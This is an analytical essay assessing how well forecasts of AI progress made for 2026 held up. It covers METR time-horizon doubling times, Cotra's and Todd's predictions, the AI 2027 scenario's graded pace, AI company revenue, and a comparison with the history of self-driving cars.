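On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra also explained the trend behind the forecast, which makes it unusually easy to examine.

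The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon and release date and shows the horizon each doubling time implies for December 31, 2026. It includes the three estimates that METR (2026) published two weeks after the forecast.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
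|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 174 days | Implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 40 hours |
| 110 days | Pace reported in November 2026 | 61 hours |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 110 hours |

All five rows are exponentials with the same starting point, so the choice of doubling time alone changes the forecast more than fivefold. In January the data already supported several of these rates, and Cotra's median was close to the slowest.

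Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On March 5, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The 89-day doubling time gives a similar figure.

Faster growth than forecast explains part of the surprise in February. At the pace implied by Cotra's median, the horizon should have been 6.4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have been 8.5 hours, and the estimate was 12 hours. On a log scale, the faster rate accounts for about 45% of the gap between 6.4 and 12 hours. The rest could be measurement noise or an unusually good model.

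Noise could easily explain that remainder. METR (2026) estimated a reduction of roughly 30% for errors in the human task times, which would bring Opus 4.6 down to 8.4 hours, almost exactly on the faster trend. Even the slower path was within the measurement's 95% interval.

Cotra also had evidence beyond the 12-hour figure. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, though these were very precisely specified. Cotra found it implausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

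For the next six months, nobody could score the forecast properly, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. METR also warns that its record is incomplete, and in August 2026 it still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The best available result is from METR's November update, and Faisal describes it as tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. Cotra's January path gives a median of 20 hours for that date, about half as long. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December, about half of Cotra's March guess. Cotra may therefore have underestimated progress in January and overcorrected in March, though "a working week" is a rough figure from a new set of tasks.

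Most of the error in the January forecast therefore seems to come from the doubling time. With a doubling time of 131 days instead of 174, the same method would have forecast 40 hours for the end of the year. A systematic error in the human task times barely changes the doubling time, as ErnestScribbler found, so it matters less than noise that affects only one model. Such noise may explain much of the surprise in February.

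Cotra also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, almost exactly the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. Extrapolation worked much better here. Lee reports a top score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Expecting a return to the slower trend

When METR's trend sped up in 2024, some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. They pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. AI companies had begun to use it heavily, and because it took only a small share of their computing power at first, they could increase it very quickly. Once it took a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power. In one version of this forecast, from early 2026, the doubling time would return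 from about 3.5 months to 7 by the end of the year.

That slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November update still has the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, although that average could hide a slowdown in the last few months, and the forecast has until the end of December. If growth had returned to one doubling every seven months early in the year, the horizon would have risen from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 30 hours in November, compared with the 40 or so that METR found. The February and November figures are both noisy, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the forecast, and the reported doubling time is better evidence.

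Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a milder form of the same mistake. In 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last and often chose a value halfway between it and the old one. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, and about 6-fold at the average of the two doubling times. At the 110 days reported in November, it grows 10-fold. Averaging was a reasonable hedge, but no data supported the trend it assumed.

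The forecasts were less accurate on some benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters on the same panel predicted even lower scores.

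Todd also blames forecasters for assuming linear growth. When a score is far below its ceiling, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects two more is making this mistake, as the IEA did with solar power. It is easy to make with percentages, which look small for a long time and then rise quickly.

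Some forecasters overestimated how much AI would have to improve to solve major open mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small. People who promised robotaxis made the opposite mistake, thinking the remaining gap was much smaller than it was.

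### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that includes a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% time horizon. The curve was this steep partly because the group expected AI to speed up AI research. It reached about 4 hours at the end of 2025 and several years in 2027.

Early results were well below the accelerating curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, up from the previous record of 20 minutes. A commenter there saw this as strong evidence against the curve, since a model was unlikely to have a horizon eight times as long by December. Another pointed out that the top score on a set of real programming problems was 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of August.

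Both were right about 2025, but the shortfall did not keep growing. Todd reports that the 80% horizon passed 3 hours in April 2026, a level most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. The scenario predicted that the horizon would reach 4 hours within nine months of publication, but the actual record took a year to pass 3 hours. Progress on this measure was therefore at most about three-quarters as fast as predicted.

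Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and reach a similar figure for its predictions as a whole. They give each quantity a pace, where 1 means that it moved exactly as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026, and their preliminary figure for July was 0.75. The result depends on how the predictions are weighted. In February, averaging over categories gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

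A pace below 1 does not show that the shape was wrong. If every event in a scenario happens at 0.65 times the expected speed, the curve stretches along the time axis but still accelerates. On that assumption, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that the scenario's rapid climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. They expect a further delay because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow.

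Testing the shape means checking whether doubling times keep shrinking. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and the 40 hours in METR's November 2026 update is 4.7 doublings longer. At a constant four months per doubling, that increase would take 18.7 months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 15.6 months. The actual gap was 19 months, which favours the steady exponential. But the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the gap would be shorter if it ended with the release of GPT-6 Astra instead of the update. The result is evidence against strong acceleration so far, but gentle acceleration remains possible.

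Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines after publishing the scenario, then shortened them again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their reasons for the change included new horizon measurements, among them the noisy one for Opus 4.6.

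*AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, overestimated progress in capability but underestimated how quickly people would pay for it. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The robotaxi companies, by contrast, overestimated how quickly use of their service would grow.

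A different objection is that the scenario's horizons do not describe real work. Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times as long as those in internal figures from either OpenAI or Google. The gap mainly reflects how much messier real work is than benchmark tasks, so a forecaster could be right about the benchmark and still be badly wrong about when AI can do a researcher's job.

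### Do self-driving's delays tell us about language models?

Some writers saw the robotaxi promises as a warning about AI in general. Their best argument is that deep learning, the method behind both driverless cars and language models, struggled with one narrow skill under favourable conditions, so it should struggle more with the full range of human work. Most adults learn to drive in months, and companies had billions of dollars, a decade of work and recordings of huge numbers of human drivers to learn from. Even so, their software kept failing in rare situations, and Uber, Lyft and General Motors gave up on building their own robotaxis. On this view, impressive demonstrations of language models are like the early rides in driverless cars, and progress will stall when the models have to deal with the unusual cases that make up much of real work.

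One argument for ignoring self-driving is that a language model's mistakes do little harm when a programmer can run its code and throw away the failures. Another is that a new model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, without factories, depots or city permits. The main argument is that researchers can measure the progress of language models directly, so if the time horizon doubles every few months, the history of a different product with a different doubling time adds nothing to the forecast.

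Events since 2025 count heavily against the prediction of a stall. The record horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 40 in a year, and revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Part of the premise was also wrong, because self-driving was late but did not stop, and its delays were never good evidence of a plateau even in driving. In late 2025 sceptics cited Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 cars as a sign that the technology was stuck, but the fleet more than doubled in the following year.

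AI company leaders' forecasts have also been closer to the mark than Musk's forecast for self-driving. Todd found that a good rule over the past 18 months was to assume that whatever these leaders expected in 6 months would take 6 to 18 months. Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years and was off by more than eight years. A sceptic who discounted AI company leaders' forecasts as much as self-driving forecasts would have been far too pessimistic about language models.

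But the argument for ignoring self-driving is also too strong, because it depends on somebody checking the work. When nobody does, a language model faces the same problem as a driverless car, and a long time horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to minutes or seconds at 99.9%. Karpathy's march of nines applies to both. The short horizons inside OpenAI and Google fit this comparison, since they come from real requests with unclear goals and missing context.

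Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is much harder to apply when success is a matter of judgement or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Driving has a related problem, because a car can make a dangerous choice many times before it leads to a crash. The sceptics may still be right about some kinds of work, although they were wrong about the trend in tasks with checkable answers.

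People also tend to mistake a task for a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software did become good at reading scans, but demand for radiologists has grown, partly because they do much more than read images. Besides driving, a robotaxi company has to clean, charge and insure its cars, help stranded passengers and satisfy regulators. Forecasters who turn a language model benchmark trend into a date for replacing workers likewise have to ask how much of the job the benchmark covers.

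Self-driving is therefore a useful guide to the threshold AI must meet and to the step from capability to use, but a poor guide to the rate or shape of progress in language models. The next good test of the analogy will be whether companies let AI agents work without review on tasks where a single mistake is expensive. If agents take over that work as quickly as they took over supervised coding, the comparison with driverless cars will be of little further use. If companies keep people checking the work for years while benchmark scores climb, the sceptics will have been right about the part of the problem that matters most to those companies.
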